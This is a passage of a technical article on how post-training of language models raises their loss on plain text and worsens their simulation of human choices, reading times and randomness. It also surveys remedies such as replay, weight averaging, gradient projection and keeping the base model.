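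Tan and colleagues found a similar relationship in 2026 when they compared how well 80 base models compressed scientific papers and code with the models' accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 questions. The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' rankings instead of their exact scores, was −0.884 (95% confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783). Adding news, fiction and the other categories changed it only slightly, to −0.871.

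For programming, the relationship between compression and benchmark scores may not be a straight line. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the earlier test, which covered only Python completion, on newer code models and found no clear correlation. On a broader set of tasks, including explaining and repairing code in several languages, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. Equal reductions in bits per character therefore went with similar percentage increases in the score, not similar increases in points.

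Model size probably accounts for much of these correlations. In Tan and colleagues' data, a curve based on size alone explains 91.5% of the variation in compression, and larger models also tend to know more facts and write better code. That is another reason not to assume the correlations carry over to post-training, which doesn't change a model's size.

### How a worse predictor can be a better assistant

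Suppose that after a question on a web page, the right answer comes next 30% of the time, a wrong answer 20% of the time, and something else, such as another question or an advertisement, 50% of the time. A base model that has learned these proportions perfectly needs an average of 1.49 bits to encode which of the three comes next. If someone asks it a question, it gives the right answer 30% of the time.

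Now suppose post-training changes the model's probabilities to 90%, 5% and 5%. It gives the right answer three times as often, but encoding what comes next on real web pages now takes an average of 3.07 bits. The model has only become less likely to produce the wrong answers and digressions that web pages contain, and needn't have learned or forgotten any facts.

Task scores also depend on whether a model answers in the expected format. Xuyang and colleagues found that test software often could not extract any code from the answers of base code models. They briefly trained the models on up to 4,995 correctly formatted examples, drawn from material the models had probably seen in pretraining. On one Python benchmark, the number of empty answers from StarCoder2-3B fell from 136 to 1. Training like this can raise a coding score a lot without teaching the model much about programming.

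*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* left out fine-tuned models because they no longer model arbitrary text. It suggests that how well a base model compresses text might predict the scores of the assistant built from it. If so, someone choosing a model to fine-tune should measure compression before post-training, because the assistant's log loss reflects both its knowledge and the changes in its behaviour.

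A higher log loss therefore matters most for uses that depend on the model's probabilities for what people write or do, and less when users only want one good answer.

### Predicting people's choices

Researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people in psychology and economics experiments. A good stand-in has to reproduce people's mistakes and disagreements as well as their sensible choices.

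In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. The transcripts include the instructions, what the participant saw and every response, but the models' log loss counts only the responses.

In one experiment, participants pressed E if a word existed and R if it didn't, and one person pressed R for "seaplane". Encoding this mistake takes 6.6 bits with a model that gives the correct key a probability of 99%, and 3.3 bits with one that gives it 90%. Post-training that raises the probability a model gives to correct answers can easily make it worse at predicting what people press.

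Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. Log loss was higher after post-training, by 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models adapted to process images. These differences are slight, since researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, but the base model had lower log loss in almost every direct comparison.

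The gap between base and instruction-tuned models seems to be growing. For Qwen, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. Differences in model size could explain some of the increase, since the latest Qwen generations have no large base models available for comparison.

Overconfidence can't be the only cause. In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the models' top choice also matched the human response less often after post-training. Overconfidence alone couldn't explain the results of Li and colleagues' guessing game either.

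Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, didn't help. It changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02, even in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

Training on human choices did help. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments that weren't in its training data, it predicted people better than before fine-tuning. The average effect was 0.28 (standard error 0.10), about twice the size of the harm from ordinary post-training. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the transcript format, but the result shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people.

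### Where history matters

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds: bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games of cooperation and coordination. For each pair and type of game, the paper compared how well the two models' probabilities correlated with what people did. The base model did better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons.

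The chat template did not cause the gap. The base model won five times as often as the post-trained one when both received identical plain prompts, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat template. Asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained models either. In that version of the bargaining and negotiation tests, they lost 105 comparisons and won 3.

Post-trained models did better in simpler situations. They won 4.1 times as often as base models on single-round games and 2.2 times as often on choices between two lotteries. They also did better on the first round of longer games, before the players had any history.

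Shapira and colleagues explain this by the difference between how people should act and how they do. In the single-round games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium correlates at 0.62 with human choices in these games, so being closer to it makes predictions more accurate. It is less useful for predicting choices after several rounds, because a player who has had two insulting offers may turn down a third that is worth taking.

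The lottery study and Psych-201 measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though post-training made predictions worse in every area of Psych-201, including risky choices. Shapira and colleagues correlated a model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each lottery, and a correlation can be high even when the probabilities are inaccurate. If 70% of people choose one lottery and 60% choose another, a model that predicts 99% and 80% has the right order but a poor log loss. Psych-201 also scores each person's choices in sequence, so a model has to adapt to that person's earlier choices.

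### Asking the model to describe a group

A post-trained model can be better at estimating how a whole group will answer if it writes its estimate as percentages. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on questions from 20 datasets about opinions, moral dilemmas, personality and economic choices. It took base models' answers directly from their token probabilities, but asked post-trained models to write a percentage for each option because those models' token probabilities were much less accurate.

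A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human answers, and 0 means doing no better than giving every option the same probability. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 before post-training and 27.6 after. Post-trained models with more than 10 billion parameters generally scored higher than their base models, but smaller ones often scored lower, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct scored −21.4. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so even a good assistant is only a rough substitute for surveying people.

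The effect of post-training depended strongly on how much people agreed. Hu and colleagues grouped questions by the entropy of the human answers, from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, a split of roughly 76% to 24% on a two-option question. On more evenly divided questions, the base models were better.

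In a further analysis, post-training directly added 6.5 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to better instruction following, and took away 1.7 points by making the models' answers less varied. But only the post-trained models wrote percentages, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of training from that of the answer method.

Centaur's results are less impressive here than on Psych-201. It scored 8.5, better than its Llama 3.1 70B base model but well below the 16.6 that ordinary instruction tuning achieved. It kept the base model's strength on questions that divide people. A base model or one trained on human choices is better for predicting what one person will do next, while a large assistant's written estimate is usually better for predicting the overall result of a survey.

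### Reading times

Psycholinguists use language models to predict how long people look at each word. Readers tend to spend longer on unexpected words, so a word's surprisal (−log2 p, where p is the probability the model gives the word) helps to predict its reading time. The goal here is for surprisal to match how unexpected people find each word, not for log loss to be low.

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) compared 26 models on two collections of human reading times. Among base models, those that predicted text better fitted the reading times worse. On the Dundee Corpus of newspaper articles, the smallest GPT-2 model scored 15.2 for fit, while Llama 2 70B scored 8.2. This is probably because large models can predict many words that surprise human readers.

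Post-training had mixed effects on how well models fit human reading times, although one might expect worse text prediction to improve the fit. Falcon models mostly improved, but Llama 2 7B's score on the Dundee Corpus fell from 10.3 to 9.0. In 32 of 34 tests, post-trained models fitted reading times less well than would be expected of base models with the same perplexity. Post-training therefore does more than make a large model equivalent to a smaller one, because the words it makes surprising aren't the ones that slow people down.

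In the same experiment, post-training doubled Llama 2 7B's perplexity per word on the Dundee Corpus, from 76 to 153, which adds one bit per word to its log loss. For Falcon 40B, the increase was only a quarter of a bit. Kuribayashi and colleagues gave the models one sentence at a time, so the increase may be smaller on longer documents.

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) also reports that instruction tuning generally didn't improve the fit to reading times, although it found no significant relationship between fit and log loss. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) trained models specifically to predict reading times, which improved the fit but worsened perplexity and task scores. A small base model is still a sensible choice for research on reading times.

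### Randomness and variety

Some tasks have no single best answer and need a model to spread its choices. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions. They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were not uniform, but the post-trained models' answers were at least about ten times further from uniform and strongly favoured 7. The problem remained after they adjusted for differences in temperature.

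Asking for ten numbers at once made the results look more even, and three of the four post-trained 70B models then matched the required frequencies better than the base model. But they did so by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to be random. Only about 0.15% of truly random sequences of this length contain no repeats, yet every post-trained model produced sequences with no repeats most often. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a real random generator does.

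Anyone who needs random numbers can use a random number generator, so West and Potts also tested games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. The model played rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, against an opponent that had access to its probabilities and always played the best reply to its most likely move. The table gives the win percentage minus the loss percentage for the 70B models.

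| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT version | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, DPO version | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, final version | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT alone did less harm than the full recipes, and the final reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 added little more. The test is extreme because the opponent has access to the model's exact probabilities. An ordinary player would have to infer the model's habits from its moves and would exploit them less efficiently.

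Creative writing is harder to judge. West and Potts had the base model and two post-trained versions write four-line poems on everyday topics, and people compared the poems in pairs. The base model won all four contests for originality, none for pleasantness, and only one for overall preference. Four contests with five poems per model are very little evidence, but the judges' preferences had almost no correlation with originality, which suggests why training on people's preferences could make writing less original.

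Lack of variety also affects a common way of checking whether a model is unsure, which is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *The Alignment Tax (2026)* tested the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and grouped each model's ten answers to a question by shared wording. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.3 groups, compared with 3.6 for the assistant's. For 28.5% of the questions, all ten of the assistant's answers fell into one group, so the method would detect no uncertainty. Because the groups were based on wording, many of the base model's different answers may have meant the same thing.

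### Scores on ordinary benchmarks

Early research found that the effect on task scores depended on model size. The Python scores in Askell and colleagues' prompting experiment followed this pattern. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues found it again after RLHF. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability, while larger ones gained. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF combined well with training in specialised skills such as coding and summarisation. InstructGPT's lower scores on several benchmarks date from the same period.

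The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses Bai and colleagues' result to argue that making a model safer can also make it more capable. It notes that every leading developer has adopted RLHF, including some with little apparent interest in safety, because it makes models more useful. One commenter objected that the gain probably comes from training models to be helpful, and that leaving out harmlessness training might produce an even more capable model. The objection is reasonable, because comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures only the combined effect of both kinds of training.

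Newer models also tend to do better on questions with a correct answer. The models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested became more accurate on MMLU, on average, but their calibration got worse. The post-trained Llama models that West and Potts tested scored higher than their base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard tests, but did worse at games and at generating random numbers.

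Post-training doesn't always raise benchmark scores. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Munjal and colleagues in which base models did better than post-trained ones on reasoning benchmarks. Narrow fine-tuning can also lower scores sharply, as the experiments on SFT showed. Outsiders can't compare the strongest proprietary models with their base versions, because the developers release only the post-trained ones. Post-trained models are still the practical choice for answering questions and writing code, since a base model needs careful prompting to do either.

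### Choosing between a base model and an assistant

The table assumes that both versions of the same model are available.

| Use | Better choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing ordinary documents | Base | Strong. Li, Yuan, Oyama and their colleagues found higher loss after post-training in nearly every pair, with Code Llama the main exception. |
| Estimating how likely a human-written text is | Base | Strong, from the same measurements. An assistant is better only for text like its own. |
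| Simulating one person's choices | Base, or a model trained on human choices | Strong for long experiments and repeated games, from Binz and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues. Single-round games can favour the assistant. |
| Simulating a group's survey answers | Large post-trained model that writes percentages | Moderate, from Hu and colleagues. The base model is better when opinion is closely divided. |
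| Answering questions | Post-trained | Good for factual tests such as MMLU, mixed for reasoning. Its stated or measured confidence may be unreliable. |
| Coding from instructions | Post-trained | Mostly indirect. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF and coding skill were compatible in large models, and Xuyang and colleagues found that base models often failed on format. |

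## How to keep the loss small

Developers have many ways to limit what a model loses in post-training, but most of the evidence for them comes from benchmarks. On-policy training helps because it causes less forgetting than SFT on answers the model didn't write. Replay is the natural first step for protecting the prediction of plain text in particular, because it keeps training the model on such text.

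### Replay

Replay mixes some pretraining text into later training. Ouyang and colleagues used it to repair InstructGPT, which they built from GPT-3 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Their first PPO models scored lower than GPT-3 on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on French-to-English translation, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

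The repaired version, PPO-ptx, maximises

E[ r(x,y) − β ln ( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ ln π(z) ]

The first part is the usual reward with a KL penalty, averaged over prompts x and the model's responses y. The second part is the average log-likelihood of passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data, so predicting ordinary text well raises the objective. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. They used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode (one response to one prompt), or about two million examples for 256,000 episodes. They also mixed 10% pretraining data into the earlier SFT stage.

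The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Replay recovered most of what PPO had lost, but it recovered much less on DROP when the prompt had no worked examples. In that test, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO with replay (PPO-ptx) 15.2. Even with replay, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long lowered its SQuAD and DROP scores to slightly below GPT-3's.

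Replay doubled the training time, but the whole PPO-ptx run still took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. People who compared the models' answers had no strong preference between PPO and PPO-ptx. However, replay lowered the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, from 75% to 69% in the largest model and from 52% to 29% in the smallest. This may be because web text contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, so a model that stays closer to web text repeats more of them.

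Ouyang and colleagues tracked log loss on pretraining text but describe the results only briefly. With four pretraining examples per episode, the loss often kept rising throughout training. They chose eight to balance this loss against speed. In early tests, 32 examples led to better human ratings but took several times as long. They don't report how much the loss still rose with eight, so InstructGPT is good evidence that replay protects benchmark scores but only weak evidence that it protects likelihood.

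### A law for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) directly measured how replaying pretraining text during fine-tuning affects a model's loss on such text, in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five GPT-2-style models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. They then fine-tuned each model separately on 12 kinds of document, including research papers, emails and code. They used five dataset sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five shares of replayed pretraining text, from 0 to 5%, for 1,500 runs in all. In each run, they measured the loss on pretraining text at the point where the model best predicted held-out documents of the kind used for fine-tuning.

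One formula fits the results for each kind of document:

L = L₀ + A D^β / ((1 + Bp) N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss on pretraining text before fine-tuning, and L is the loss on it afterwards. D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the replayed share of the training mix. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of document (β here is unrelated to the KL penalty).

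For arXiv papers, A is 1,523, B is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. For the 41-million-parameter model and 30 million fine-tuning tokens, D^β is 175 and N^α is about 430,000. Without replay, the middle term is 1,523 × 175 / 430,000, or 0.62, and adding E gives a rise of 0.68 nats per token. With 1% replay, 1 + Bp is 6.44 and (1 + Bp)^α is 3.97. Dividing the middle term by 3.97 reduces it to 0.16 and the total rise to 0.22. The table repeats the calculation for other replay shares and for the largest model.

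| Replayed share | Rise for 41M model (nats per token) | Rise for 1.27B model (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.06 |

In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model bigger. With 1% replay, the small model forgets as much as a model with 6.44 times as many parameters would without replay. Using ten times as much fine-tuning data doubles the formula's middle term.

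Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% of pretraining data is enough to prevent forgetting, but by their own formula the smallest model still loses 0.22 nats per token with 1% replay and would lose half as much with 5%. The benefit also depends on the new documents. According to the fitted constants, 1% replay removes about half of the middle term for Wikipedia articles, three quarters for arXiv papers and 96% for a set of mathematics problems, which are very unlike ordinary web pages.

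Replay can't remove E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 for nearly every kind of document. Bethune and colleagues argue that this part of the rise would appear even if the fine-tuning data were entirely pretraining text. The learning rate is gradually reduced at the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and fine-tuning at a higher constant rate undoes some of that gain. Even without replay, E is more than half of the rise for the 1.27-billion-parameter model. Reducing the learning rate again at the end of fine-tuning might therefore help a large model more than extra replay would, though Bethune and colleagues kept the rate constant in all of their main runs.

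The values in the table come from the fitted formula, not from individual runs. The formula's average error for arXiv papers is 0.48% of the total loss, or about 0.014 nats if the loss is 3 nats. The large model's saving of 0.04 nats is only two or three times that error, while the small model's saving is much larger relative to it.

In these experiments, replay barely changed how well the models learned to predict the new documents and sometimes helped when those were scarce, although training took more steps to reach the best point. One typical run used only about 600,000 pretraining tokens. Replay does need enough different text, because models that saw the same few passages repeatedly began to memorise them, and their loss on other pretraining text rose.

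These models were small and were learning to predict another kind of document, a task much closer to pretraining than RLHF is. The formula doesn't carry over to a modern assistant. For 36 billion parameters and 10 billion fine-tuning tokens, the arXiv constants predict a rise of 0.08 nats per token without replay, but the Seed-OSS assistant of that size has a loss about 0.41 nats higher than its base model. InstructGPT needed eight pretraining examples per episode, rather than one per hundred training examples. A team using RL would have to find its own ratio by tracking log loss on held-out plain text during training.

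Teams that start from someone else's model usually can't get its pretraining data. They can use public web text instead, which would probably give most of the same benefit, since the aim is to keep the model good at predicting ordinary documents in general.

### Stronger KL penalties

Most RLHF recipes already include a KL penalty, so raising it is the easiest change to try. Ouyang and colleagues did this on their 1.3-billion-parameter model with replay switched off. They measured the penalty against GPT-3 itself and raised its coefficient β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the normal value. SQuAD and DROP scores still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. With replay switched on, a replay weight γ of 20 or more restored both scores with little loss of reward.

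The penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts. Computing it on ordinary documents too would amount to replay with the base model's probabilities as the targets.

A moderate penalty is still worth using because it improves the answers. Human ratings of InstructGPT were best with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. In DPO, β plays a similar role. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* varied it from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that at higher values the model usually kept more of its general ability but learned less of the new preferences. None of these experiments reports the penalty's effect on plain-text loss.

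### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction has 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1% as many.

Training fewer parameters uses less memory, but the evidence is mixed on whether it also disturbs the model less. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with several other remedies while training two existing assistants to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT followed by DPO. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. StrongReject and WildChat test safety.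 Higher scores are better throughout.

| Version | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.3 | 71.1 | 56.6 | 15.8 |
| No remedy | 43.3 | 69.0 | 99.9 | 59.4 |
| LoRA | 16.8 | 61.2 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| Weight averaging | 62.1 | 70.2 | 83.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixing in general instruction data | 59.2 | 66.7 | 75.7 | 17.6 |
| Gradient projection | 57.7 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 45.8 |

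LoRA did far more damage here than ordinary training. With DPO alone, however, LoRA helped, raising the IFEval score from 41.2 to 59.0. A low rank limits how many directions the weights can move in, but not how far, so the outcome can depend heavily on the learning rate and the length of training.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found that LoRA reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Bethune and colleagues left LoRA out of their study because earlier work had found that it usually fits new data less well than training all the weights, so there is no comparable measurement of LoRA's effect on pretraining loss. LoRA may be most useful for plain text because its correction can be removed. Dropping the added matrix product BA leaves exactly the original model.

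### Averaging the weights

Another inexpensive remedy is to train the model as usual and then move its weights part of the way back:

θ_average = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

Here θ₀ is the weights before a training stage, θ is the weights after it, and α is the share of the change to keep. The averaged model is no larger or slower than the original. Trying several values of α requires more testing but no further training.

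Lin and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B. They first fine-tuned it on conversations, then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness by repeatedly sampling several answers, picking the one with the highest reward and training on it. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while commonsense scores rose at first and then fell.

At almost every level of reward, averaging preserved more of the benchmark scores than early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights, or training the model to match its earlier outputs. It also beat a KL penalty in a separate comparison using PPO.

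Replay did better than averaging only on reading comprehension, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Averaging did better on commonsense questions and translation. Lin and colleagues point out that the replayed text, about 400 million tokens, was only 0.03% of the original corpus and may have contained too little material for some skills. This doesn't contradict Bethune and colleagues' success with far less text, because a small random sample of documents can be enough to protect average log loss without including much French, for example. Replay may therefore look better in a test of likelihood than in a test of translation.

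Lin and colleagues measured the damage from RLHF alone, starting from a model that had already gone through SFT. To reverse the damage from SFT, a developer would have to average with the base model instead. Oyama and colleagues found a nearly straight line when they mixed Llama 2 models, which suggests that keeping half of the change from post-training would leave about half of the extra loss. If the same is true of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, keeping 80% of the change would leave about 0.05 of its 0.062 extra bits per byte.

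Averaging is therefore a worthwhile way to recover likelihood only if the assistant keeps more than a proportional share of its useful behaviour. This was partly true in Sun and colleagues' results, where averaging recovered about four fifths of the lost IFEval score and kept about three fifths of the gain on StrongReject, but less than half of the gain on WildChat.

Different layers may need to be averaged differently. Lin and colleagues found that averaging only the early layers could improve both the reward and the benchmark scores. They also developed a method that divides the model into several parts and searches for the best α for each. They report that this improved the trade-off further, including on Mistral-7B.

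### Removing harmful directions from the update

Averaging shrinks the whole change, including the harmless parts. Sun and colleagues propose gradient projection, which is meant to block only the harmful parts during training.

Suppose a safety update changes the weights by a small amount Δ, and g is the gradient of the loss on some general task. The loss on that task then changes by approximately g · Δ. If Δ is at right angles to g, this product is zero and, for a small enough step, the task is unaffected. The method collects gradients from a few general tasks, turns them into a set of perpendicular unit vectors U, and subtracts from the safety gradient everything that lies along them:

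g̃ = g_safe − U(Uᵀ g_safe)

In two dimensions, suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the general task's gradient points along the first axis. The projected gradient is (0, 4). A small step η lowers the safety loss by 16η along the projected gradient, compared with 25η along the original, so the projection slows progress on safety. It also discards updates that would have improved the general task, because it removes all movement along the first axis, whether that movement helps or hurts the task.

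Sun and colleagues protected two directions, one computed from a dataset of helpful answers and the other from a dataset about truthfulness. Each direction needed only 100 to 200 examples. They recalculated both every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT, because the directions become less accurate as the weights change.

For Llama, projection recovered about three fifths of the lost IFEval score and kept most of the safety gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, safety training lowered IFEval from 64.3 to 51.9 without projection but only to 64.0 with it, and projection had little effect on safety. The method doesn't protect every ability, though, because Qwen's MMLU score was lower with projection (70.6) than without it (72.1). SFT took 61% longer with projection and 125% longer when Sun and colleagues mixed in general data.

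That mixed-in data consisted of instructions and answers, not pretraining text, so the comparison doesn't show that projection is better than InstructGPT's kind of replay. All the results are benchmark scores. The method could directly protect a model's ability to predict plain text, because it works with any loss that has a gradient, including log loss on news articles or novels. But a few directions might not be enough for such varied material. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness, Qwen's score on a test of short factual questions fell from 3.3 to 1.9. Also protecting truthfulness restored the score.

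### Choosing gentler preference data

Some preference pairs do more damage than others. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* gives each pair a risk score made up of three parts:

- The difference between the starting model's average log-probability per token for the preferred response and for the rejected one. A large difference in either direction means more risk. The model has either little left to learn from the pair or a strong existing preference to overturn.
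- The difference in length between the two responses, since a large one can dominate the training signal.
- The similarity of the pair's vocabulary to that of general tasks. Pairs with a similar vocabulary turned out to teach the preferences less well.

To check these scores, the researchers divided a set of pairs into fifths and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each fifth separately. Training on the safest fifth by the first score lowered average benchmark results by 0.08 points, while training on the riskiest lowered them by 3.48. The model also learned the preferences less well from the riskiest fifth, so leaving it out involved no trade-off.

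The full method keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. The table gives its results for Llama on harmlessness data. The last column shows the increase in the share of held-out pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response.

| Training data | Benchmark loss (points) | Preference gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
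| Lowest-risk 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from training on less data, since a random 5% of the pairs reduced it almost as much as the selected pairs did. Selection had more effect on what the model learned. It also had a clearer effect on forgetting in Qwen2.5-7B, where benchmark scores fell by 0.13 points with selected pairs and 0.70 with random pairs.

Scoring the pairs takes little compute, at most one pass through the data with the starting model. The experiments didn't measure loss on plain text, but a team could still use the random 5% as a baseline and check whether it needs all of its preference data before adopting a more elaborate method.

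### Combining two models at the time of use

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use the fine-tuned model and its parent, the model before fine-tuning, without changing either. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The parent then receives the question and that answer and writes the final response, with instructions to trust the answer unless it contains concrete errors.

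They tested 19 pairs of models on mathematics, coding and estimating the nutritional content of meals. The mathematics models' average scores show how the combination works:

| Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |

Combining the two models kept nearly all of the new skill and recovered nearly all of the old one. A fine-tuned model can also be combined with a model other than its parent. Gemini 3.5 Flash estimated nutrition more accurately when it was given answers from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B than either model did alone.

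This approach needs no training, but it requires running two models in turn for every question. It also needs a parent that can follow instructions, and the parents were often assistants themselves, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A raw base model would probably be much less reliable. The method can't reduce log loss on plain text, because scoring a document doesn't involve writing an answer. But the idea of keeping the earlier model and using it for what it still does better also applies to scoring.

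### Alignment during pretraining

If a base model already tended to behave well, post-training might not need to change it as much. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems making safe choices in high-stakes situations.

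They then gave the models scenarios with one safe and one unsafe option. The ordinary base model chose the unsafe option 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios from sources the researchers hadn't used to write the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. The difference persisted after both models had gone through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the unsafe option 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

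The added documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points after post-training. Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, but it was uneven. When the documents were present throughout pretraining, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%. When they were added only near the end of pretraining, ARC-Easy fell 2 points but MMLU fell from 53% to 47%. Each run took about 20,000 hours of H100 processor time, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to find out how much of the loss was due to chance.

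A developer can also apply the method to a finished base model. Training one on another billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half replayed text, produced most of the same benefit. After post-training, these models chose the unsafe option 15% of the time, compared with 13% for models trained on the documents from the start.

Tice and colleagues didn't measure plain-text loss. Their method may reduce likelihood only slightly, because learning to predict synthetic articles is still learning to predict text, and the Seed-OSS base model with instruction data in its pretraining was almost as good a predictor as the one without. But they still applied full SFT and DPO afterwards, so any effect of those stages on prediction remains. To reduce that effect, developers would have to use the better starting point to do less post-training, which the study didn't try.

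### Keeping the base model

The simplest remedy is to save the base model and use it whenever the probabilities matter. This removes the whole increase in plain-text loss for those uses without weakening the assistant.

Keeping both the original and the post-trained model mainly requires more storage and memory. A model with 36 billion parameters takes up about 72 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a service that keeps both versions ready needs about 144 gigabytes. If post-training used LoRA, one copy of the original weights is enough, because the same program can switch LoRA's small correction on for conversations and off for documents.

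A compressor that handles both documents and chat logs can score each file with the base and post-trained models, encode it with the better one and record the choice in a single bit. The compressed file is never more than one bit longer than with the base model alone.

Using separate base and post-trained models doesn't help when a single response needs both an assistant's behaviour and a base model's probabilities, as when the assistant should sound like one of many different people in a conversation. Only the developer can use this remedy for models such as gpt-oss, whose base version isn't public.

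## Is the cost unavoidable?

Keeping the base model for prediction and using the post-trained model as the assistant avoids the loss in prediction, but it takes two models. A harder question is whether one model could be a good assistant and still predict plain text as well as its base model. Li and colleagues argue that it probably couldn't, because acting and predicting require different probabilities.

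### The argument from planning

The best predictor spreads its probability over every word that could plausibly come next, even if there are fifty of them. Writing an answer is different, because each token the model samples becomes part of the context for the next. A base model that samples from a broad distribution will sometimes pick a bad token and then continue as if the mistake were deliberate. If each token had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, 39% of 500-token answers and 86% of 2,000-token answers would go wrong.

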